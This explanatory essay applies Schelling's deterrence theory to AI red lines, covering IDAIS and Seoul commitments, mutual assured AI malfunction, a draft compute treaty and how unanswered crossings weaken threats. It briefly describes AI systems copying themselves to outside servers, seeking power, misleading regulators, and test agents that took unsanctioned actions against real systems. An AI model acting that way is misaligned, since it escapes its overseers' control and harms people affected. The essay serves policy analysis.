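# What AI red lines do, and what is lost when one is crossed without a response

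## What an AI red line is and what counts as crossing it

An AI red line is a publicly stated limit on what AI systems may be able to do, how they may behave or how people may use them. Whoever states it means that crossing it is unacceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to humanitarian law and arms control, including the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those bans rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition because managing them is not enough. Since 2024, scientists, AI companies and governments have all issued such limits for AI or asked others to.

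Suppose a group of governments announces a red line that no AI system may copy itself to outside computers without permission. They add that any company whose system does this must shut it down and may not buy advanced chips for a year.

To the company, this is a threat. Its engineers would like to give a new AI agent broad internet access and a payment card so that it finishes jobs faster, but the company must now weigh that benefit against the possible loss of a year's chips. How much weight it gives that loss depends on whether it believes the governments would carry out the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in his theory of commitment.

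The same sentence gives the company and its rivals a shared limit. Each might pay for stronger containment if the others did too, but none wants to be the only one. They could argue for months about how much containment is enough, whereas "no copies outside" is simple enough that each can expect the others to settle on it. Schelling called this kind of choice a focal point.

Then a hosting firm abroad finds a copy of the system running on a server that nobody at the company rented. Here the line works as an alarm, because almost anyone can understand that something governments had called unacceptable has just happened, even though few people can tell from a technical report how dangerous an AI system has become.

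The governments in this example are the issuer of the line, meaning the party that states it. The target is the party that could cross it. Although the line is nominally about an AI system, the target is the company, because a chip ban can only deter the people who build and run the system. The audience is everyone else who watches what happens, such as foreign governments, investors and newspaper readers. One party can hold several roles. Rival companies are targets, but they are also part of the audience when another company crosses the line. A company that publishes limits for its own models is both issuer and target, so outsiders have to trust it to act against itself.

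What members of the audience know about each other also matters. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the hosting firm reports the stray copy in confidential letters to ten ministers. All ten now know, but each may believe that the other nine don't, and a minister who expects no support is unlikely to propose a chip ban. If the firm holds a press conference instead, the ministers learn nothing more about the copy, but each learns that the other nine have heard and that they know this about him or her. A public line helps create this common knowledge because everyone has agreed in advance what the news will mean.

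### Capability, behaviour and use

Writers on the subject usually divide AI red lines into limits on use and limits on behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, makes this distinction. Limits on use restrict what people may do with AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for AI video surveillance. Limits on behaviour apply to the system itself, whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams even if that would help with a legitimate request.

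A third kind of red line, on capability, limits what a system could do, whether or not it ever does it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, lists applications, capabilities and behaviours separately. This separation is useful because the three kinds of crossing happen at different times and are seen by different people.

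The AI Act's ban on public social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct, is a red line on use. Somebody has to set up such a scheme to cross it, and a court can punish them afterwards. A group of scientists in Beijing drew a red line on behaviour in 2024, under which no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence. Crossing that line also takes an action, but it may be one that no person intended. An example of a red line on capability is OpenAI's "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, above which the company has said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level during training, on the company's own computers, possibly before anyone has tested for it, and at that point nothing has gone wrong yet that outsiders could see.

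Small changes of wording move a line from one group to another. The imagined line is about behaviour. The Beijing scientists wrote that no AI system "should be able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance, which is a much stricter line about capability. A model that could escape but never tries would cross the Beijing line but not the imagined one.

Governments have mostly prohibited uses of AI rather than capabilities. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. As a result, Schwab and colleagues write, "enforcement waits on harm". Only 22 percent of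 all the provisions they mapped, including prohibitions and other duties, are in binding law.

People need to be able to tell which side of a red line a system is on. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how experts could set one boundary where conduct is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely not, then use case studies to shrink the grey area in between. This method suits self-replication fairly well because copying is an identifiable act. It is a poor fit for power-seeking, since a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task is, in some sense, gaining power.

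Even for the imagined line, it is unclear whether a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) counts without the software to run them, whether a cloud account that the company itself rents is "outside", or whether a user who told the agent to do whatever it takes has given permission. The Beijing scientists answered one such question by counting the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability as a form of copying. That raised the larger question of where to limit self-improvement. Participants at the London meeting pointed out that companies already use AI to train and improve AI, so any limit has to be set partway through an existing process, and someone will call it arbitrary wherever it is set.

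### Who has drawn lines so far

The Beijing lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) contains five lines, which cover copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage, and systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four. From the start, the signatories proposed the lines as an "international coordination mechanism", but they had no power to enforce them.

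Companies followed in May, when sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The number later rose to 20. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a parallel statement. The companies pledged to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The words "unless adequately mitigated" change what counts as a crossing, because a model may reach a Seoul threshold if its developer has the right safeguards in place. The companies wrote their thresholds into safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie each level of dangerous ability to required safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

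The most prominent attempt to get states to agree on red lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have the lines operational and robustly enforced by then. The organisers gave examples but did not endorse any particular line, and they left the drafting to scientists and diplomats.

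Their own timetable was more modest than the headline. By the end of 2026, they hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing states launching them. Talks that opened in December 2026 would not produce working, enforced limits by the end of that year.

As of early December 2026, there is no such agreement. The closest is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a September statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the President of the European Commission, published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They ask UN members to explore a new institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not set any thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined the statement when it was released, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes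 frontier AI control call* (2026). The same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Two days later, the organisers of the Global Call and a partner group published a new appeal on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves itself. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) reminded governments of the deadline and asked them to open negotiations on thresholds "now", which implies that none had yet done so.

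In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which commits them to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. It sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that it is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His target date is in late 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's.

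### Five kinds of crossing

Because there are few agreed red lines and many private ones, people will often disagree about whether one has been crossed. Five possible endings to the earlier example of the stray copy on the foreign server help illustrate this.

| Kind of crossing | What happens in the imagined case | Unanswered? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in full | The company shuts the system down, and the governments block its chip purchases for a year. | No |
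| Answered in part | The company shuts the system down, but the chips keep arriving. | Yes, as regards the chips |
| Disputed | The company insists that a customer gave permission, and the governments cannot agree whether that counts. | Not while the dispute is real |
| Ignored | Everyone accepts that the system broke the rule, and nothing follows. | Yes |
| Avoided | A month before the copy turns up, the governments rewrite the line to allow backup copies, or withdraw it. | Not in the strict sense |

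A crossing is unanswered when the relevant parties recognise it and the response that the issuer stated or clearly implied beforehand does not follow. Recognition matters because governments that hold back when they honestly doubt the facts might still respond if they were sure. The response also has to be the one announced. If a government threatens a chip ban but only gives a stern speech, the crossing is still unanswered, because a company that had weighed the loss of a year's chips will see that it has avoided that loss.

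Disputes are the easiest category to abuse, because a target can escape a penalty just by keeping the argument going. It therefore matters a lot who decides whether a crossing has occurred. At present, according to CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". A company that sets a red line for itself and also judges whether it has crossed it can keep a case classed as disputed for as long as it likes, or never disclose it.

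An issuer can avoid a crossing by moving the line first. Sometimes there are good reasons to do this, such as when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. But anyone who remembers the old wording sees a system doing what the issuer once called unacceptable, with no consequence. By the definition, no crossing went unanswered, but the audience may well conclude that one did, especially if the change came shortly before the old line would have applied. The Future Society's report includes an idea from the London meeting that would at least make such changes visible. Developers would make tamper-proof cryptographic commitments about a system's capabilities and constraints before deployment, so that nobody could quietly alter the record later.

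All of this assumes that the issuer named a response, but many issuers of AI red lines have not. The IDAIS signatories proposed registering large training runs and limiting access to world markets to countries with adequate rules. These measures are meant to prevent a crossing, and they do not specify what should happen to a developer whose model turns out to be able to copy itself.

Events in July 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a red line has been crossed and whether the crossing got a response. The UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. One of the Beijing lines is that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own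 that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. These agents may or may not have had that ability, so whether the line was crossed is open to dispute. Even if everyone agreed that it was, they could still disagree about the response. The developers investigated and published what happened, which might satisfy someone who thinks disclosure was the proper response but not someone who expected a halt. The text of the line can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't specify a response.

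OpenAI's cyber threshold is easier to judge because the company attached a specific action to a specific level. If a model reaches that level and development continues without the safeguards, the crossing is unanswered, judged by what OpenAI itself said it would do. If an issuer hasn't said what it will do, an observer can only ask what the target had clear reason to expect at the time, based on the issuer's past conduct or what it did in similar cases. Often the target had no particular reason to expect anything.

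## The red line as a threat

Carrying out the chip ban in the earlier example would hurt the governments as well as the company. If they cut a large AI developer off from new chips for a year, its customers suffer, chipmakers lose sales, and a foreign rival may catch up. The company can work this out too, and may conclude that the governments will settle for a fine once a copy of its system has turned up abroad.

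Schelling (1960) studied the military version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he treated deterrence as persuading an opponent that restraint is in the opponent's own interest. A deterrent threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. But the opponent has to believe it, and that depends partly on how much carrying it out would harm the side that made it.

Some threats are believable without any effort. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that no one seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted they would defend France. A government's threat to shut down an AI system that was attacking the national power grid would also be easy to believe. It is much harder to believe that a government would punish its most valuable company because a model scored too high on a laboratory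 test.

### How to make a threat believable

Schelling's solution was commitment, in which an actor makes it impossible or damaging for itself to go back on its word. Both the threatener and the target know that the threatener will be tempted to back down later, so the threatener has to remove that temptation in advance, where the target can see.

One way to make a threat credible is to give up the option of retreat. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy keeps advancing, which gives the enemy a reason to advance. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to attack soldiers who have no choice but to fight.

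A tripwire force works in a similar way. In the 1960s about 7,000 American troops were in West Berlin, far too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Soviet leaders knew that no American president could have stayed out of the war after those deaths.

A government can also stake its reputation on a threat. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling read it as aimed mainly at the Soviet bloc and meant to make backing down intolerably damaging for the United States. This works because threats depend on one another. A country that fails to react in one place will find it harder to convince anyone that it would react in another. For the same reason, a government can stake its reputation only so often. Schelling wrote that Congress would "cheapen the currency" if it passed such a resolution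 for every small territory it cared about.

Another method is to use domestic law. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. An enemy who knew about the directive would have less hope of frightening the cabinet into surrender.

Governments could copy some of this for AI. The threat of a chip ban would be more believable if a statute imposed the ban automatically once an independent laboratory confirmed the stray copy, and if only a vote of parliament could lift it. Ministers who wanted to spare the company would then have to do so in public. A speech by one minister is a much weaker commitment, since the next minister can ignore it. Issuing forty red lines with the same chip ban behind each would make the threats less believable, because no one would expect a government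 to do itself that much damage forty times.

### Threats, promises and warnings

A threat commits the speaker to hurting the target if the target takes a certain action, even though the speaker would usually rather not do so. A warning describes harm that the speaker would play no part in causing. If a security researcher tells a company that thieves will steal its model unless it improves its defences, that is a warning, and the company only has to judge whether it is accurate. With a threat, the company also has to judge whether the speaker will carry it out.

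Every deterrent threat needs an accompanying promise that the listener will be spared if he complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot", the other person has a reason to stop only if he also believes that he won't be shot for standing still.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. To deter, the threatener sets up the consequences and waits, leaving the timing to the opponent. To compel, the threatener usually has to start hurting the opponent and continue until the opponent gives in. The threatener also has to set a deadline, or the opponent can keep putting off compliance, and explain how much is enough, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" is clear.

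A red line on capability can shift from deterrence to compellence. Before a training run, a government can try to deter a company from building a model with a forbidden ability. If the company discovers the ability afterwards, the government has to compel it to give up something it already owns. The government then has to specify whether the company must delete every copy of the weights or only lock them away, and whether the demand covers smaller models trained on the first one's output and the notes that would let the company repeat the run. The company will also wonder whether obeying will bring a second demand. Since nobody may have intended the crossing, the government could face this harder task suddenly.

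### When a threat deters

Let G be what the target gains by crossing the line, C what the response would cost it, and p the probability that it expects the response to come. On average, crossing pays if G is larger than p times C. The threat therefore deters only if

p × C > G.

Suppose wider internet access for its agents is worth $2 billion to the company, and a year without chips would cost it $10 billion. The company will hold back if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 20 percent. That chance depends partly on whether the company would be caught. If it believes only one stray copy in four would be discovered, the governments have to convince it that they would act in more than four out of five of the cases they learn about. Those being threatened don't always decide by average outcomes. A company close to bankruptcy, or a state that expects a rival to dominate it, may gamble at odds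 that a more secure one would refuse.

The threat's condition describes the target's choice only if the target can see where the line is, can stay behind it, believes that crossing it will bring the response, and expects to be spared if it complies. AI makes each of these requirements harder to meet.

Berlin shows why the line has to be clear. The western sector was a sharply defined piece of land with Western troops on it, and the Soviets left it alone. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, which let Western governments conclude, when the Wall went up, that they were not obliged to use force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this. The Beijing scientists' line against AI systems that "unduly" increase their own power has the same weakness, because a government that would rather not punish anyone can always decide that an increase was justified.

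A threat also requires that its target be able to stay behind the line. Schelling wrote that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or cannot control himself. AI developers can hear and understand a threat, but they don't fully control which abilities their systems develop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the field has no reliable way to predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities. A developer that cannot tell which training run will produce a forbidden ability can only stop well short of the line or hope not to cross it. A threat works better if it applies to something the developer chooses, such as how much computing power to use or whether to run an agent without supervision.

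Companies tend to doubt that crossing a red line will bring a response where none has come before. Most of the AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in middle-power jurisdictions are not even binding, so a company there has little reason to think a response is likely.

The target's hope of being spared also fits into the arithmetic. Let q be the probability that the target expects to suffer the same harm even if it complies. Complying now costs it q times C on average, and the threat deters only if

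(p − q) × C > G.

If the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the governments will cut off its chips anyway, perhaps to help a domestic competitor, the chance of a cutoff after a crossing must be 30 percent rather than 20 to deter it. If a cutoff is equally likely whether or not the company crosses the line, no punishment is large enough, since the company has nothing to lose by crossing. Schelling (1960) made the related point that a country too capable of disarming its enemy in a surprise attack may provoke the enemy into striking first.

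### Small steps

A target can also get past a line in small steps, without ever clearly crossing it. Schelling called this "salami tactics" and gave the example of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim too far. Each move is so close to the last that punishing it would look absurd.

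Splitting a violation into small steps can weaken the threat of a ban. Suppose the company divides its $2 billion gain into ten steps worth $200 million each, and each step looks so minor that the chance of a chip ban is only 1 percent. If a ban would cost the company $10 billion, the expected cost of a step is $100 million, half of what it brings in, so every step is worth taking. The chance of at least one ban over all ten steps is a little under 10 percent, less than half of the 20 percent needed to deter the company from doing everything at once.

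A red line in AI development is easy to cross in small steps. A company can let agents write some of its research code, then most of it, and then let them choose some experiments. A person might approve each result at first and later approve only summaries, so there may be no particular day on which the work becomes autonomous.

Schelling suggested a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable". If small violations sometimes bring a large reaction, exploiting loopholes is less tempting. That may suit a nuclear power facing border incidents, but it is awkward for a regulator. Its fines have to survive in court, where a company will ask why it was punished for something its competitors did without penalty. A regulator does better with a line based on something it can count, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

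### Why a company's own threshold deters nobody

OpenAI's pledge to halt development at its "critical" level of cyberattack skill is a promise rather than a threat, because the halt would cost the company money and benefit the public. The pledge can't threaten OpenAI, which is free not to halt, and it gives rivals nothing to fear, because they would gain if OpenAI did.

A promise can still be worth something, but it needs commitment as much as a threat does. Schelling argued that commitments would be worthless if the people who made them could undo them by saying so, and a company can usually amend its safety framework by publishing a new version. The reactions it expects from others hold it to the old version. Employees might resign, customers might leave, or a court might find that the company had misled investors.

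The threshold can deter once somebody outside is prepared to impose such a cost. If a law fines a developer for breaking its own published safety policy, the developer still writes the line, but the regulator makes the threat. In the condition, p is then the chance of a fine and C is its size. Such a law also gives the developer a reason to write a weaker policy next time, unless the law sets a minimum.

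### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The clearest proposal for an AI threat between states is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in early 2025. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project first. If every state expects this, they argued, none will make an open bid for dominance.

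*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. A state might never have to do any of this if the threat led others to police themselves. The paper notes that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it.

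The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM would act before its rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

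A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project needs less commitment behind it than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation is hard to believe in because it comes too late to save anybody, while sabotage could still save the state that carries it out. If a government believes that a rival's success would end its independence, it will want to attack whether or not it has said so, which makes its statement closer to a warning than to a threat. Much of the disagreement about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is over whether governments will believe this strongly enough, and early enough, to risk a war.

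#### Where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, "fully autonomous AI research and development", rather than today's AI-assisted research. Their example of a clear case is a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without people. A lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could catch up.

Wildeford and Delaney's first objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that nothing in AI development resembles the launch of a nuclear missile. If the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually, China faces a "salami slicing problem" and has no obvious moment to object. The London participants' remark that companies already use AI to improve AI suggests the same problem.

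Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also influence behaviour without setting an exact line. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line at "AGI", a loose term for AI as capable as people, would be too vague to shape expectations. They want states to clarify the line through continuing talks. If talks fail, an early act of minor sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

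The power grid is a weak comparison for handing research over to AI. Everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, even if nobody knows in advance exactly how large an outage would bring retaliation, but a handover may involve no single event that everyone would notice. The grid's survival is also poor evidence that vague red lines work, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. The idea that minor sabotage can mark the line is stronger, but the target would learn where the line was by being attacked, and a target that thought it was behaving acceptably may see the attack as aggression.

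#### Whether anyone could see a crossing

Jason Ross Arnold explains why AI progress is hard to observe in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and better use of data. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Development may also be spread over many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can confirm it.

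Poor visibility can lead to two kinds of mistake. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. Or China might adopt a powerful new design that American spies miss, and nobody would act in time. In the deterrence condition, missed crossings lower p and false alarms raise q, so both weaken the threat. More spying may not help much, because the access needed to monitor a project is close to the access needed to steal from it, and the target may respond to either with more secrecy.

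The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption behind stopping dangerous projects by force, which is that others can detect and interrupt some level of progress before it is too late. MIRI's David Abecassis argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, which would make it useless as a red line.

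Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it is faster, they say, states could draw the line earlier to leave more room for error, and use inspections to support it. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That may be right as a defense of MAIM over an uncontrolled race, but it gives no reason to expect the threat to work when neither side can see the other's progress.

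#### Whether anyone would dare to respond

A state can deter sabotage with threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be graver still. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also commit itself in advance to massive retaliation against any sabotage, and move its computers underground. Neither side would then have left itself a way to back down. Schelling's methods help the side that commits first and leaves the other with the last chance to back down, but they don't help if both sides commit and neither does so.

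Hendrycks and Khoja think a known ladder of escalation reduces this danger, because states can begin with limited interference and negotiate before anyone fires a missile. They also expect norms to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, objected that MAIM may not deter even if everyone believes the threat. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If V is the value of finishing, then G and C are both V, and p times V is less than V whenever p is below 1, so the state may as well try. To deter it, sabotage has to bring a further loss, such as other data centres or years of trade. If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, that further loss has to exceed one ninth of V.

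In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja propose tying the threat to especially risky methods, above all the recursion, and leaving ordinary AI development alone. A state could then keep its valuable AI industry by complying, but would put it at risk along with the forbidden project if it refused. They also argue that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, which would slow it down.

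The narrower line helps only if the target trusts that sabotage will stop when the recursion stops, and if the threatening state is not racing towards the same goal. The threatening state also has to trust the target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, and consider it especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage to dominate others. Such a promise is hard to make because nobody could punish a state with overwhelming power for breaking it.

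In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Oscar Delaney estimated how likely a Chinese threat is to work if the United States leads. He gave a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment. If it does, he gave a 60 percent chance that it acts strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied, these give the threat about a 25 percent chance of working. The inputs are one analyst's judgements, but they show how several fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely outcome. A threat with those odds could still be worth making if the alternative is worse, though the possible failures include a war between nuclear powers.

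### A treaty that spells out the threat

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, drafted a treaty that would put a similar threat into law. Arms control treaties often leave the possibility of force unstated, but they made it explicit because they think that the agreement depends on deterrence and that deterrence works better when everyone understands the consequences.

The proposed red line is a quantity of computation. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, and training runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is below what DeepSeek used for R1, about 4 × 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A developer can calculate the number of operations before a run starts, so it can stay within the limits without predicting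 what the model will be able to do. Unauthorised work beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

Gradual progress could weaken even this line. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to ask for approval. This is why the draft also restricts research on better training methods and lets a technical body change the limits.

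The draft is much more specific than MAIM about what happens after a suspected crossing:

| | Mutual assured AI malfunction | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Fully autonomous AI research, to be clarified through talks | Fixed limits on computation and unmonitored chips, plus restricted research |
| Checking the facts | Spying at first, with inspections later if states agree | A reply to any concern within 36 hours and an explanation within 5 days; access for inspectors within 24 hours of an approved request |
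| Response | Escalating sabotage | Sanctions and other pressure first where time allows, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort |
| Assurance | Sabotage tied to the riskiest methods | A public statement of the targets and of the conditions for stopping; no annexation or regime change |

The last row shows the largest improvement by Schelling's standards. A state that attacks under the treaty must announce what would make it stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Other members agree in advance not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression, which should make the threat easier to carry out and so more credible. A member that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence.

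The weak point is the treaty's executive council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China, and act by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. To get around this, the draft lets any member act alone on "credible evidence", but the council's later review of that action also requires consensus. The two powers could make a joint threat against a smaller country that would be hard to doubt, but if one threatened the other, the threatened country would still have to judge whether its rival would really attack.

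## What happens to a threat that is not carried out

Suppose the stray copy turns up, everyone agrees where it came from, and the governments do nothing. The company escapes a penalty it knew it was risking. Its rivals see this and will remember it when they next consider giving their own agents more freedom.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that a precedent like this could do damage far from where it occurred, because what a country does about one commitment changes what others expect it to do about the rest. He imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union take California, then attacking in full force when Soviet troops tried to take Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", he wrote, because the Americans, by letting them into California, had virtually told them they could have Texas.

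His argument has five steps:

1. A threat deters only through what the target expects the issuer to do.
2. The target cannot see how much the issuer is willing to suffer in order to respond, so it looks at what the issuer has done before.
3. The same willingness affects the issuer's other threats, at least those that the target puts in the same class.
4. A failure to respond in one place therefore makes the target expect less of a response elsewhere.
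5. The issuer knows this, and the target knows that it knows. The issuer thus has a reason to resist even small losses, which makes its threats about small things easier to believe.

Interdependence among threats can strengthen a threat as well as weaken it. Schelling thought the United States had stayed committed to Berlin because leaving under pressure would have made the Soviets doubt its other threats. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* tested this kind of reasoning in a survey experiment. A country known for standing firm may act more boldly because it expects its opponent to give way, and the opponent can foresee this. In the experiment, such beliefs about the other side's beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the effect of a reputation.

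Schelling did not claim that every threat depends equally on every other. He doubted that the United States could ever tie itself to Pakistan as closely as to Britain, however many treaties it signed. But he also quoted an ancient case in which Rome's refusal to defend one ally, the Spanish town of Saguntum, put off a potential one. After Hannibal destroyed the town, Roman envoys asked another Spanish people for their friendship, and an elder told them to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum.

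### One silence, two conclusions

A simple calculation shows how much the reason for a failure to respond can matter. A developer would gain 10 by crossing a red line and lose 40 from any response. The issuer may be firm and respond to 90 percent of crossings, or weak and respond to 10 percent. The developer can't tell which, and at first thinks both equally likely. It also trusts the issuer to leave it alone if it complies.

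The developer therefore sees a 50 percent chance of a response, which gives crossing the red line an expected loss of 20. That is twice the gain, so the threat deters the developer.

Then another developer crosses the line and the issuer does nothing. Out of 100 issuers in this position, 50 firm and 50 weak, five of the firm ones and 45 of the weak ones would stay silent. Only five of those 50 silent issuers are firm, so the chance that this issuer is firm has fallen to 10 percent. The chance that it will respond to the next crossing is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. The expected cost of crossing is now 7.2, which is less than the gain.

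Now suppose that even a firm issuer would have responded to that crossing only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because a war had broken out the same week and ministers were occupied with it. Then 35 of the 50 firm issuers would have stayed silent, along with the same 45 weak ones, so the chance that a silent issuer is firm is 35 in 80, or about 44 percent. If the next crossing comes in an ordinary week, the chance of a response is 45 percent and the expected cost is 18, which is still enough to deter.

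| | Before the crossing | After a silence that is hard to excuse | After a silence with a good excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the issuer is firm | 50% | 10% | About 44% |
| Chance of a response next time | 50% | 18% | 45% |
| Expected cost of crossing | 20 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Gain from crossing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No | Yes |

The general rule is that each silence multiplies the odds that the issuer is firm by

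chance that a firm issuer would stay silent ÷ chance that a weak issuer would stay silent.

In the first case this ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. In the second it is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or seven ninths, so the silence is only weak evidence about the issuer. But after six silences of the second kind, each with a good excuse, the expected penalty for an ordinary crossing falls to 9.8 and the threat stops working, even though no single silence weakened it much.

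The developer also has to know about the excuse and believe it, but an issuer can always invent one afterwards. When the Berlin Wall went up, American diplomats argued that nobody had violated their country's essential rights, and Schelling judged that these statements "were not fully persuasive". He thought the wall would have embarrassed the United States less if the country had planned all along not to oppose it and had made diplomatic preparations. An issuer of an AI red line could similarly prepare by publishing the exceptions along with the line.

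### The dispute over reputation

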